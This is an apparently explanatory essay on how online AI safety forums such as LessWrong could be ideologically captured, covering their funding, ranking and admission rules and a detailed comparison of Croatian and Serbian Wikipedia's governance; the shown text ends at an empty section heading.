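# Ideological capture of online AI safety forums: how it happens and what protects against it

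## The forums where AI alignment is debated, and what it means to capture one

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Much of the public debate about it takes place on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Anyone can read these forums, and researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits post there alongside amateurs. A subgroup ideologically captures a forum when it gains lasting control over what the forum shows, rewards or permits, and uses that control to promote its ideology regardless of the merits of the arguments. Capture would matter more here than on most discussion sites because alignment researchers use these forums for some of the work that other fields do through journals.

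### Who runs the forums and who pays for them

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog and seeded it with his essays from the older site, according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry. After some years of decline, a full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that also runs a conference venue in Berkeley. The people and organisations that grew up around the site are known as the rationalist community.

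LessWrong is officially about human rationality, but it hosts many posts about AI. The team behind the site says in its FAQ that this is partly because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, and his writing drew in people who cared about both subjects. Google Analytics counted about 4.2 million users of the site in 2025, though visits by AI agents now inflate such figures.

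Donations pay for all this. According to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and Lightcone over $2.3 million by July 2022, while the Future Fund had given $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. The Future Fund was the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, no longer makes grants to Lightcone, which now depends mostly on private individuals. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $2 million for a year's operations, and donors had given about $1.46 million through that page by June 2026.

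The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller and stricter site that the LessWrong team built and maintains on LessWrong's code and database. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum and opened in October 2018 after a trial of some months, according to the EA Forum's wiki. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explains that the designers tied the two sites together so that established researchers could talk at a high level without shutting newcomers out. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. In 2021 there were only 50 to 100 members, from organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. An independent board that includes representatives of the major alignment organisations oversees major decisions.

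The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. Alignment is one of several topics there. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the site, which opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog and relaunched in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. For years most of its code came from the LessWrong team, as the EA Forum's staff acknowledged in *Who runs the Forum*, so the two sites ran on similar software.

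*What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), by the forum's interim head, reports that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a farewell post by the person who had led the team for about two years, reports that the Centre cut the forum's staff time from about five full-time posts to about two in 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. The departing lead also wrote of no longer trusting "the community itself to be good at self-correcting". This is one insider's view of the general health of discussion, and the post doesn't claim that a faction controls the site, but the writer had seen the forum from the moderators' side.

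### Why alignment research appears there before journals

AI alignment is debated on online forums mainly because they are fast. The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote on the EA Forum that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but an online forum seemed to them to offer faster and more thorough peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research non-profit Apollo Research, similarly told Transformer for its late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in this field.

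Habit plays a part too. The same article includes an informal list by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, of reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

The drawback is weaker checking by outsiders. The publication Transformer argues that a small and closely connected community can mistake groupthink for truth when funders and researchers share the same few buildings. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so in a sense the criticism comes from inside that community. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, have a narrower complaint. They grant that work spreads extremely fast online and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but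 they find the feedback very uneven, and all but the most popular work often gets no expert review. If they are right, popularity on a forum decides which work gets checked as well as which work gets read, so anyone who could steer popularity would also steer the checking.

The Alignment Journal may take over some of this role. By about September 2026 it was inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October. But its editors decline position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review work on AI governance. Arguments over strategy, such as whether to slow AI development or which research programme deserves funding, will probably stay on the forums, and these are the arguments that ideology can influence most.

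### How a post reaches its readers

LessWrong's moderators screen what new users submit, then sort posts into Frontpage posts and Personal blogposts. Frontpage posts have to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. Everything else is a Personal blogpost, including most posts on divisive topics or the community itself. According to LessWrong's guide to the two classes, Personal blogposts do not appear by default in the homepage's list of latest posts, though readers can switch them on. A moderator therefore influences a post's visibility before voting has properly begun.

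Next come the votes. Users vote a post up or down, and the sum is its karma, with votes from high-karma users counting for more. The homepage list has long used a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News, which a LessWrong developer sets out in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here age is the time since publication, and a and b are constants. For easy arithmetic, let b be 2 hours and a be 1.5. A two-hour-old post with 10 points scores 10/8, or 1.25. A fourteen-hour-old post with 40 points scores 40/64, or about 0.63, so it ranks lower despite having four times the karma. It would need 80 points to match the newer post's score. Early votes therefore strongly affect who sees a post, and a handful of downvotes in the first hour can push it down the rankings before most readers have visited the site.

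The developers can also adjust the result. They gave a default boost to posts tagged Rationality and World Modeling when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. Around 2024 they gave logged-in readers a new default list, half of it ranked by the formula and half picked by an outside recommendation service. In early trials the service raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 20 to 30 percent, but by favouring the most clickbait-like titles. The team then forced it to take half its picks from posts more than a year old, accepting fewer clicks. They added another feed in 2025. A few staff members made these choices, which changed what thousands of people read.

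Posts also reach readers in two ways outside the ranking. About three times a week, moderators mark a post as Curated, and it is emailed to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Any post with a new comment also appears in the Recent Discussion section, which sorts only by time, so a post with little karma can resurface if people keep commenting on it. The EA Forum also ranks posts by karma and recency, and by default it gives less weight to posts about the community.

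*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) distinguishes four roles in an online community: ow, moderator, author and reader. One person may have several of these roles. Its definition of a moderator covers anyone who shapes the flow of content from authors to readers, including a viewer who flags a bad video, so everyone who votes on LessWrong is a moderator in a small way. Owners have the most power because they run the software and so decide who can moderate and how. Nobody inside the community can appeal against them. A group that wanted to control a forum could try to dominate the votes, join the moderators or win over the owner.

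### What capture is, and what it is not

The idea of capture comes from the study of governments. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, describe state capture as a firm, interest group or other minority taking over a state's governing mechanisms for personal, ideological or financial ends. They trace the concept to work by Hellman and co-authors (2003) on countries leaving communism, where markets opened faster than governments could build the institutions to regulate them. Capture differs from ordinary corruption because it gives someone control over the rules themselves. A factory owner who gets to write the pollution law, for example, doesn't need to bribe an inspector to ignore a leak.

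An online forum user who runs a few fake accounts to push up one post is cheating, but hasn't captured the forum. In governance capture, one form of ideological capture, a subgroup takes over the moderators' or administrators' powers and rewrites or ignores the rules, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia between about 2011 and 2020. A subgroup can also capture a forum without holding any official role if it controls the votes firmly enough and for long enough.

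Concentrated power alone does not show that a forum has been captured, though. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a small group of early leaders consolidated power over time in most Wikipedia-style projects. They conclude that online communities which stay democratic are the exception. If concentrated power were enough to prove capture, most online forums would count as captured, and the term would be of little use.

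Four other things can be mistaken for capture. One is honest persuasion. Thirty people may argue for a view so well that most of a forum comes to share it, and the front page will then look one-sided although nothing has gone wrong. The difference from capture is that people still read the next good objection and can still be persuaded by it.

Drift is a change in a forum's typical views or norms that nobody controls. It results from who joins, who leaves and what is fashionable. The growing share of AI posts on LessWrong looks like drift in subject matter, since AI became more important and more people joined to write about it. The site's owners used their tag boosts to counter the trend, which makes it unlikely that they engineered it.

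Ordinary bias is harder to distinguish from capture, because the two feel the same to an author on the receiving end. People vote for conclusions they like, and LessWrong's FAQ leaves plenty of room for this by telling users that an upvote means "I want to see more of this". Such bias lowers epistemic quality, meaning how well a forum's procedures lead members to true beliefs, correct errors and let good minority arguments be heard, but it doesn't require a controlling group. In 2025, researchers quoted by Transformer warned of confirmation bias in studies of "scheming", or covert misbehaviour by AI models, because a tight-knit set of authors wrote most of these studies. Better methods could answer that charge of bias without anyone losing a position.

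A specialist consensus can also be right. A physics forum quickly rejects designs for perpetual motion machines, and its senior members all vote the same way. They can say what is wrong with each machine, and a working one would change their minds, though some inventors will still call the rejections dogma. The AI Alignment Forum openly aims for a high standard "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good work wrongly left out. Such a filter will give some authors a real grievance even when the people running it are fair.

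### Three tests

Three questions help to tell capture from its lookalikes.

1. **Control.** Does an identifiable subgroup control what readers see, or the rules?
2. **Merit.** Do good contrary arguments fail because of who makes them or what they conclude?
3. **Reversal.** Can members undo the control from inside, through votes, appeals or a change of moderators?

A forum is captured in the full sense only if the answers to the control and merit questions are yes and the answer to the reversal question is no. For drift, ordinary bias and honest persuasion, the answer to the control question is no. For a sound specialist consensus, it may well be yes, since experts often run the forums in their field, but the answer to the merit question is no.

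Merit is the hardest of the three to establish because someone has to judge which arguments were good, and if forum members do it, their judgments will reflect the forum's flaws. Better evidence comes from having outsiders rate rejected posts without knowing who wrote them, or from comparing near-identical arguments that were received differently. Reversal is also complicated on privately run sites. LessWrong's users, for example, cannot vote Lightcone out, and although they could use the public code to start a new site, readers would not automatically follow.

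Suppose a forum about city transport has 2,000 members, thirty of whom are devoted to trams. They write well, and after a year most posts favour trams over buses. So far this is persuasion. Then the thirty privately agree to vote down every post favouring buses within an hour. An engineer posts a table of costs that favours trams, and it gets 40 points. A month later the engineer posts a similar, equally careful table that favours buses, and it is off the front page by lunchtime. Posts now rise or fall by their conclusions rather than their merit, and the group is close to controlling the forum. But it has only manipulated the forum, not captured it, because the moderators are independent, can see the voting pattern, and cancel the votes.

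Now suppose that three of the thirty had already become the moderators. They declare posts about buses off-topic, ban the people who complain, and choose their own successors. All three tests now indicate capture, specifically governance capture. This is so whether or not trams really are better. If they are, the members' belief is true, but they could no longer have learned from the forum if it were false.

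Real cases are seldom documented so clearly, and the losing side of an argument often calls the winners "captured". People who lost fairly tend to describe their experience in the same terms as people who never got a hearing. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. He may be right, but he names an influential group without identifying any means of controlling a forum, and sincere enthusiasm would have produced much the same surge. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was in effect pulling back from some of its own work in the area, so at least one large laboratory felt free to change course.

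The winning side's account is no more reliable than the losing side's. Moderators who favoured one side would most likely say they were upholding standards, and they might believe it. An accusation of capture therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on either side's account, such as voting data, moderation logs, the text of rejected posts, or a record of when a rule changed and who changed it.

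## A documented takeover: Croatian Wikipedia compared with Serbian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia is the best-known case of governance capture on an online platform. A small group of administrators controlled it from about 2011 to 2020 and filled it with the views of the Croatian far right. Wikipedia keeps a public record of who edited what, and outsiders could compare the Croatian articles with those in other languages, so the evidence does not depend only on the losing side's account. Researchers could also compare the whole edition with Serbian Wikipedia, which opened in the same month, on the same software and in a closely related language, and seemed to escape capture.

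Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. Volunteers in each one write most of their own rules and choose their own administrators, who can block users and delete pages. All editions share a few principles, such as neutrality. Elected volunteers called stewards have powers across all editions. The Wikimedia Foundation, the US non-profit that runs the sites, rarely interferes in local affairs. An edition's administrators therefore have about as much freedom as the moderators of many forums.

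### How the group took control

Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from people who spoke to Kharazian and colleagues. The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. They first gained control of appointments. Wikipedia's "bureaucrats" can add or remove administrators, and for a time one second-generation administrator was practically the only active bureaucrat on the Croatian edition. People rose through personal ties to a core group. The Foundation later concluded in an assessment that this group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

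Later, another prominent administrator set up private channels on services such as Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the site as more or less unanimous. Private talk among administrators is normal on Wikipedia, for example when they are gathering evidence for a disciplinary case, but a steward told the researchers that administrators should never make key project decisions that way.

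According to the same steward, this administrator also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see the technical data behind accounts, such as IP addresses. Checkusers are an edition's first defence against sockpuppets, which are extra accounts run by someone who pretends to be a different person. One of the two later fabricated technical data to try to clear the administrator in an abuse investigation. The group also commonly used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections, so its own appointees were among the few people able to expose the fraud.

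The administrators could then deal with critics one at a time. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and administrators cited other rules when it suited them. One editor recalled that an administrator blocked someone for hate speech after that person pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another said administrators watched for new edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. Anyone who saw only one of these cases might have taken it for ordinary, if fussy, enforcement.

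Many editors gave up and left. Their departure strengthened the group, because fewer people remained to vote against it, check articles or defend blocked users. Several interviewees described the edition as "locked" to anyone outside the group.

### What happened to the Jasenovac article

Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state in Croatia during the Second World War. More than 83,000 people died there, mostly Serbs, Roma and Jews, according to Milekić (2018). Other editions of Wikipedia called it a concentration camp or a death camp, but the Croatian edition listed it as a *sabirni logor*, a collection or detention camp. The Croatian edition's administrators defended the term by falsely claiming that it was a synonym for a concentration camp and by arguing that the Ustasha had used it themselves.

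For a time the article also contained the terms "concentration camp" and "extermination camp". In about September 2018, the administrators changed the description to "labour camp", a phrase that had spread through a recent book by Igor Vukić. He is secretary of an association which maintains that only about 1,500 people died at Jasenovac under the Ustasha, mostly of illness. The book became one of the article's main sources, though the article gave Vukić's conclusions without page numbers and cited press reviews instead. It also cited Roman Leljak, a self-proclaimed archive expert who puts the number killed at 1,654, and it cast doubt on the official list of victims. Kharazian and colleagues add that versions from 2017 to 2020 gave equal weight to historians' figures and the much lower estimates of known deniers.

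Honest editors also choose terms, add new books and give space to a second view. On a healthy edition, someone who objected could have changed the text, argued the point on the discussion page and asked an administrator to step in. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators were defending the text, so objectors could not turn to them for help.

The case passes all three tests for capture. An identifiable group controlled the rules and the content. Good arguments against the group's positions failed, and professional historians and the other language editions provide an outside standard for judging that those arguments were good. Members tried for years to undo the group's control from inside but could not.

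### How outsiders ended it

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, dates Wikipedia editors' complaints about the edition to about 2007 and critical press stories to 2010. In 2013 editors opened a "request for comment", a public discussion on the site where the language communities handle shared business. That year, Croatia's education minister told students to use other sources. The group stayed in power for seven more years. The Foundation's assessment later described the "evident failure" of the request-for-comment system to fix the problem, and found no adequate alternative.

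In November 2020 the leading administrator, known as Kubura, was banned from all Wikimedia sites through another request for comment. One participant there said Kubura had an "army of socks". Others in the group also lost their powers. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but according to Smallbones, volunteers had imposed it before the Foundation's outside expert began work in February 2021. The assessment came out that June. When readers of *The Signpost* objected that it gave the Foundation too much credit, Smallbones agreed that the volunteers deserved it, after ten years of trying "with little help from the WMF". Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

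The people who ended the capture belonged to the wider Wikimedia movement but not to the Croatian edition. Unlike ordinary Croatian editors, they could remove an administrator without the other administrators' consent.

Recovery was slow. The assessment warned that banned administrators might return under new accounts and recapture the edition. In June 2021 the edition's page on administrators still didn't describe how to remove one. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules on administrators' conduct, but a blocking policy was still only a proposal that October. A newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that keeping vandals out took much of the time needed for other work, such as writing rules. The atmosphere had changed, though. One editor said the new administrators had welcomed an article on Croatia's minority languages that would have been "impossible" under the old ones.

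### Why the Serbian edition seemed to escape

The Foundation's assessment attributed the capture partly to a 2003 decision to give Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian separate editions, even though the languages are mutually intelligible and a joint Serbo-Croatian edition already existed. The assessment argued that this let editors sort themselves by viewpoint and deprived each edition of the mix of opinions that usually keeps articles balanced. It recommended choosing administrators jointly across the editions and exploring a full merger.

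Kharazian and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete, since the same split produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions. To find out what else had differed, they conducted 15 interviews between April and October 2022. Five interviewees worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four on the Serbian edition, five across many editions and one on English Wikipedia. The researchers analysed the interviews using grounded theory, which involves labelling passages of the transcripts, grouping the labels into themes and building an explanation from the themes, instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. None of the three researchers spoke Croatian or Serbian fluently, so they also read machine translations of the two editions' discussions about governance, and found the same themes there.

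Their explanation has three factors. The first is an edition's value as a target, which depends on how many people read it and how strongly nationalist stories resonate with its community. The Bosnian edition had the fewest potential readers. One editor said the Serbo-Croatian edition was "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, and another called it a place for outcasts. Neither edition was worth much to a nationalist group. The Croatian and Serbian editions were both valuable targets, so this factor can't explain why they developed differently.

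The second factor is how open the administrator group was. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia said that early on, anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two became a bureaucrat. This brought in many people with differing politics. One Serbian editor described the balance between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", and another thought it had helped in messy disputes that no single clan had ever been dominant.

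The third factor is formal organisation, above all written limits on what administrators may do. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing administrators who abused their powers or lost the community's confidence. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to rig the vote with sockpuppets. Serbian editors also had a well-organised local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia. Its public work made outsiders more likely to notice an attempted takeover, though it did not control content.

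| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2003 | February 2003 |
| Native speakers of the language | 4.9 million | 7.3 million |
| Articles | 213,000 | 662,000 |
| Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | 181 | 318 |
| Devices used to read it (monthly average since 2016) | 4 million | 4 million |
| Early route to becoming an administrator | Personal ties to the core group | A month of editing |
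| Written procedure for removing administrators | None as of June 2021 | Yes |
| Written blocking policy | None as of October 2022 | Yes |

*Figures and descriptions from Kharazian and colleagues.*

The researchers combine the factors into a model of risk. For an edition of little value to a would-be captor, the risk is low whatever its governance. For a valuable one, the risk depends on the other two factors, which form a two-by-two grid:

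| Valuable target | Closed administrator group | Open administrator group |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal limits on administrators** | Moderate risk | Low risk (Serbian) |
| **Reliance on personal authority** | Highest risk (Croatian) | Moderate risk |

An open group without formal limits still carries a moderate risk, because if anyone can become an administrator after a month, thirty zealots can too. Serbian Wikipedia's early policy would have been reckless if the edition had never adopted rules for removing administrators.

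### How far to trust the explanation

The researchers derived the model from these two cases, so its fit with them is not a test. Bri and Bayer (2024) reviewed the study under the headline *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, which presents the explanation as established. The researchers only propose it, and they say they cannot know whether it applies elsewhere.

Two of the four cells in the grid are also empty, because Croatian Wikipedia was both closed and informal, while Serbian Wikipedia was both open and formal. Nobody can tell from this pair whether openness alone or written rules alone would have saved the Croatian edition, or whether it needed both. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing which safeguard a forum should adopt.

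The interviews have weaknesses too. In 2022 the interviewees were recalling events from as far back as 2004, and they already knew the outcome. The account of Serbian openness comes largely from a founder of Serbian Wikipedia, who also supplied much of the contrast with the Croatian edition. The researchers contacted two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles, but neither replied. Most interviewees already regarded capture as a threat, and many had spent their own time fighting it. The public record supports the central facts, such as the blocks, the bans and the missing rules. It gives less support to claims about the second generation's motives, such as that one administrator wished to "rule Wikipedia".

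A rival explanation is that Serbian Wikipedia has more editors, and so more people to notice and resist abuse. An early version of the study by Kharazian and colleagues described the two editions as "roughly similar in size and age", a phrase missing from the published abstract. The Serbian edition has three times as many articles and 1.8 times as many active editors. Most of the gap in editors reflects the number of speakers. Per million native speakers, the Serbian edition has about 44 active editors and the Croatian edition about 37. However, the counts start in 2016, when the group had already been driving Croatian editors away for years, so they don't cover the gap in 2006, when it would have mattered most.

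It is also unclear whether closure caused the capture or resulted from it. In the study's account, Croatian Wikipedia was closed and informal, which gave a faction its opportunity. But the administrator group was closed largely by the people later accused of capturing the edition, so restricting appointments to friends may have been their first act of capture rather than a weakness they exploited. The missing rules may also have resulted from the capture. Administrators who benefit from having no removal procedure are unlikely to write one, and the page that the researchers cite as lacking it dates from 2021, after the capture.

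Both accounts may be partly right. The founders' withdrawal came first, but a small group would have found it harder to take over if the founders had left behind a removal procedure and a dozen active bureaucrats. Old versions of the rule pages are probably still available. They could help to establish whether Serbian Wikipedia adopted its limits on administrators before anyone seriously tried to take control, and whether the Croatian edition already lacked such limits in 2005.

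Other editions offer some support. Kharazian and colleagues point to public complaints about the Azerbaijani edition that closely resemble the Croatian ones. They describe abuse of blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. That discussion ended in 2019 when one administrator was removed, and a steward acknowledged that the deeper problems remained. Editors or researchers have reported similar arrangements on the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. But all of these cases came to attention because something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the well-read editions with closed, informal administration that stayed healthy. Researchers could do this, since there are over 300 editions.

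The Chinese edition suggests that capture can also happen through outside pressure on trusted insiders. In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China, citing concerns about infiltration. Press reports alleged that administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in elections and harassed other volunteers. Maggie Dennis of the Foundation warned that trusted insiders can become "vulnerable to exploitation and harm by external groups" (Hong Kong Free Press, *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation*, 2021). Open appointments and election rules offer little protection against pressure on people who already hold office.

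The Serbian edition has since become harder to fit to the model. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia users, including administrators, from all its sites, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). Three more administrators then gave up their powers. The magazine *Vreme* had questioned the edition's neutrality in 2024, citing nationalist and revisionist articles about the Yugoslav wars. In 2025 another magazine, *Radar*, reported pro-government language in the edition's coverage of anti-corruption protests. The Foundation's 2021 assessment had already described the edition as susceptible to nationalist bias.

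There is little evidence that a faction had captured Serbian Wikipedia. If one had, the study's example of resilience failed within a few years of the interviews. The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans, but it usually doesn't. An experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six banned editors had no apparent connection with one another and did not seem to act as a political group. They included supporters of the government, opponents of it and people whose editing had been fairly apolitical. Nobody has publicly shown that they controlled appointments or drove out critics, as the Croatian group did.

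The edition may also have become less open. By April 2026 it had just ten active administrators for over 704,000 articles. A policy of promoting everyone who stayed for a month is weak evidence of who holds power twenty years later, so the model would have to allow for openness being lost.

The bans also show a drawback of relying on the Foundation to intervene. When it doesn't publish its reasons, members can't tell whether it has removed a faction or people it disliked. Some Serbian editors signed an open letter of protest, and readers of *The Signpost* contrasted the bans with Kubura's, which followed years of public complaints.

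### What carries over to a discussion forum

An encyclopedia has one article per subject, so whoever wins the dispute over the Jasenovac article decides what every reader sees, and the losing version survives only in the page's history. A forum can have many posts on the same subject, and a critic's post can stay up beside the one it attacks. To suppress criticism, a group has to delete posts, push them down the rankings or discourage critics from writing again. This makes complete control harder on a forum, but partial control may be harder to prove because the group can point to the dissenting posts that remain.

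Outsiders also have less to compare an AI safety forum with. Anyone who read Croatian and English could compare the Croatian article on Jasenovac with the English one, and historians could judge both. No similar reference text exists on whether AI companies should slow down or which alignment research deserves funding.

The methods of control carry over more directly. Forums also have people who appoint moderators, private chat channels for moderators, and rules about tone or relevance that someone could apply more strictly to one side. Someone on a forum can also see whether several accounts share an address or vote together. In the tram enthusiasts example, honest moderators spotted the voting pattern and cancelled the votes. Croatian Wikipedia also had people who could see this kind of data, but the group had chosen them. It therefore matters as much on a forum as it did there who can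 inspect the data and whether anyone independent can check their findings.

The lessons about elections apply least to AI safety forums. Wikipedia's volunteers elect their administrators, while paid staff run LessWrong, so a group with forty sockpuppets could not vote itself into office there. For the same reason, promoting everyone who stays for a month has no obvious equivalent on a site with professional moderators. Forums can set written limits on moderators, though the owner can usually rewrite them.

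Croatian editors could also appeal to the wider Wikimedia community when every local remedy had failed. That community took years to act, but it had the authority to remove their administrators. Members of a privately owned forum usually have no one above the owner to appeal to.

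## Who may post: admission rules and machine-written submissions

Anyone could start editing Croatian Wikipedia, and the administrators removed unwelcome people afterwards. The AI safety forums instead check people before they have written much. A group that controlled those checks could quietly keep its critics out. If the checks were easy to pass, a group could also bring in as many of its own accounts as it liked, and language models have made passing them much easier.

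### How a newcomer gets in

LessWrong's staff read each new user's first post or comment before it goes live, then approve or reject it, usually with a reason. They set out this process in 2023 in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Letting weak posts through for voters to downvote would have relied less on the staff's judgment, but many people would then have seen posts that did them no good.

Some of the standard reasons for rejection, such as muddled reasoning or an unclear introduction, would apply on any site. Others depend on knowledge of LessWrong. Moderators can turn down a post that ignores earlier discussion familiar to much of the site's audience, or one that is "missing some rationality basics", which include focusing on predictions and putting numbers on uncertainty. Long-time readers already know all this, though newcomers can learn it. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*,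 also from 2023, a moderator defended having a barrier by comparing the site to a university, which admits undergraduates as well as professors, but not everyone.

Rejected posts stay visible in a public moderation log, so outsiders can check the moderators' judgment. Rejected authors can message the staff, raise the matter in a monthly open thread or write a post about it. The last two options are less useful to newcomers, whose comments and posts presumably have to pass the same review.

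Once a user is admitted, software limits how much they can write. The limits depend on total karma and on "recent karma", the net score of the user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding their own votes.

| User's karma | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total of −1 or less | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, total below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
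| Recent karma of −1, from 3 or more downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma of −5, from 4 or more downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma of −15, from 4 or more downvoters | 1 post a week; also 1 comment every three days if total is 500 or less |
| Recent karma of −60, from 5 or more downvoters, total of −1 or less | 1 post every four weeks |

*A selection of the limits in force in January 2025, from *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*.*

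A note on the same page restricts the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, but several of the listed limits don't include that condition, so users can't easily tell which ones apply to them.

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person or a small clique from silencing someone, but it works less well than the designers hoped. One user pointed out that one person's strong downvotes, which count for several points each, can trigger the limit if they fall on a few replies. A moderator agreed, explaining that people who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers like most of their work, so they already meet the minimum and one person's strong votes can then get them limited. The moderator thought that this user probably shouldn't have been limited. The user later found the limit gone after complaining.

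The EA Forum uses the same automatic limits but is less strict about admission. Its moderators also review a new user's first post or comment. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), the moderators put most of what isn't spam on the Frontpage, move a minority to the author's personal blog, and mostly reserve bans for clear spam. A weak first post therefore usually stays on the site, where few people see it.

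The Alignment Forum is the strictest of the three. To become a member, a researcher has to win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of very good alignment work on LessWrong. An outsider therefore has to be admitted to LessWrong first. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough. The Croatian administrators also chose newcomers they trusted, which is one reason to watch this rule. But a researcher who fails to become a member can still publish on LessWrong, while a blocked Croatian editor had nowhere else on the site to go.

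### How many people the gate turns away

The best public figures come from the LessWrong moderator Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*. In comments that seem to date from mid-2025, Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an "emergent" AI they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table put the average nearer 8 a day for the latest month, up from less than one. Raemon found the lower figure puzzling because the team was processing about 30 new users each morning, sometimes 60, and seemed to reject more than half, probably more than three quarters, as machine-written slop. The table and Raemon's estimates may cover different kinds of submission. If three quarters is right, about seven or eight newcomers got in on an ordinary day.

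In *LW Account Restricted*, moderators told a restricted user that they spent a couple of person-hours a day on moderation and had too much content to read it all thoroughly and give good feedback. Two hours spread over long essays from 30 newcomers a day would come to four minutes each. The figures may come from different years, but moderators still have to judge a post largely by how it looks at first glance.

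### Two ways for a gate to fail

An admission rule can admit bad posts or reject good ones, and tightening it usually reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 first submissions a month. Of these, 900 are spam, slop or hopelessly confused, 60 are good posts in the forum's usual style, and 40 are equally good posts by people from other fields, who write differently and start from different assumptions.

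| | Submitted | Loose gate admits | Strict gate admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad posts | 900 | 180 (20%) | 18 (2%) |
| Good posts, familiar style | 60 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Good posts, unfamiliar style | 40 | 38 (95%) | 20 (50%) |
| Bad posts as a share of all admitted | | 65% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar style as a share of good posts admitted | | 40% | 27% |

*Invented numbers.*

Most readers would prefer the strict forum, because only a fifth of its new posts are bad, compared with about two thirds on the loose one. But the strict forum has also lost half the good posts from outsiders, and its members mostly won't know because they never saw those posts. If this goes on for years, the forum will drift towards the views of people who already sounded like its members, even if every moderator is fair.

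Suppose a coordinated group sends in ten people who have studied the forum and copied its style. At the strict gate's 90 percent rate, nine of them get in, while an honest economist or sociologist has an even chance of getting in. A strict gate that relies on style is therefore poor protection against such a group. To keep the group out, moderators have to look at what the accounts do together, which they can't see in a first post.

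The real error rates of LessWrong's admission decisions are unknown. Blind ratings by outsiders could fairly easily measure how often it wrongly rejects posts, since the moderation log already holds the rejected posts. But the log has no record of people who never submitted a post.

### Academics who stay away and outsiders who complain

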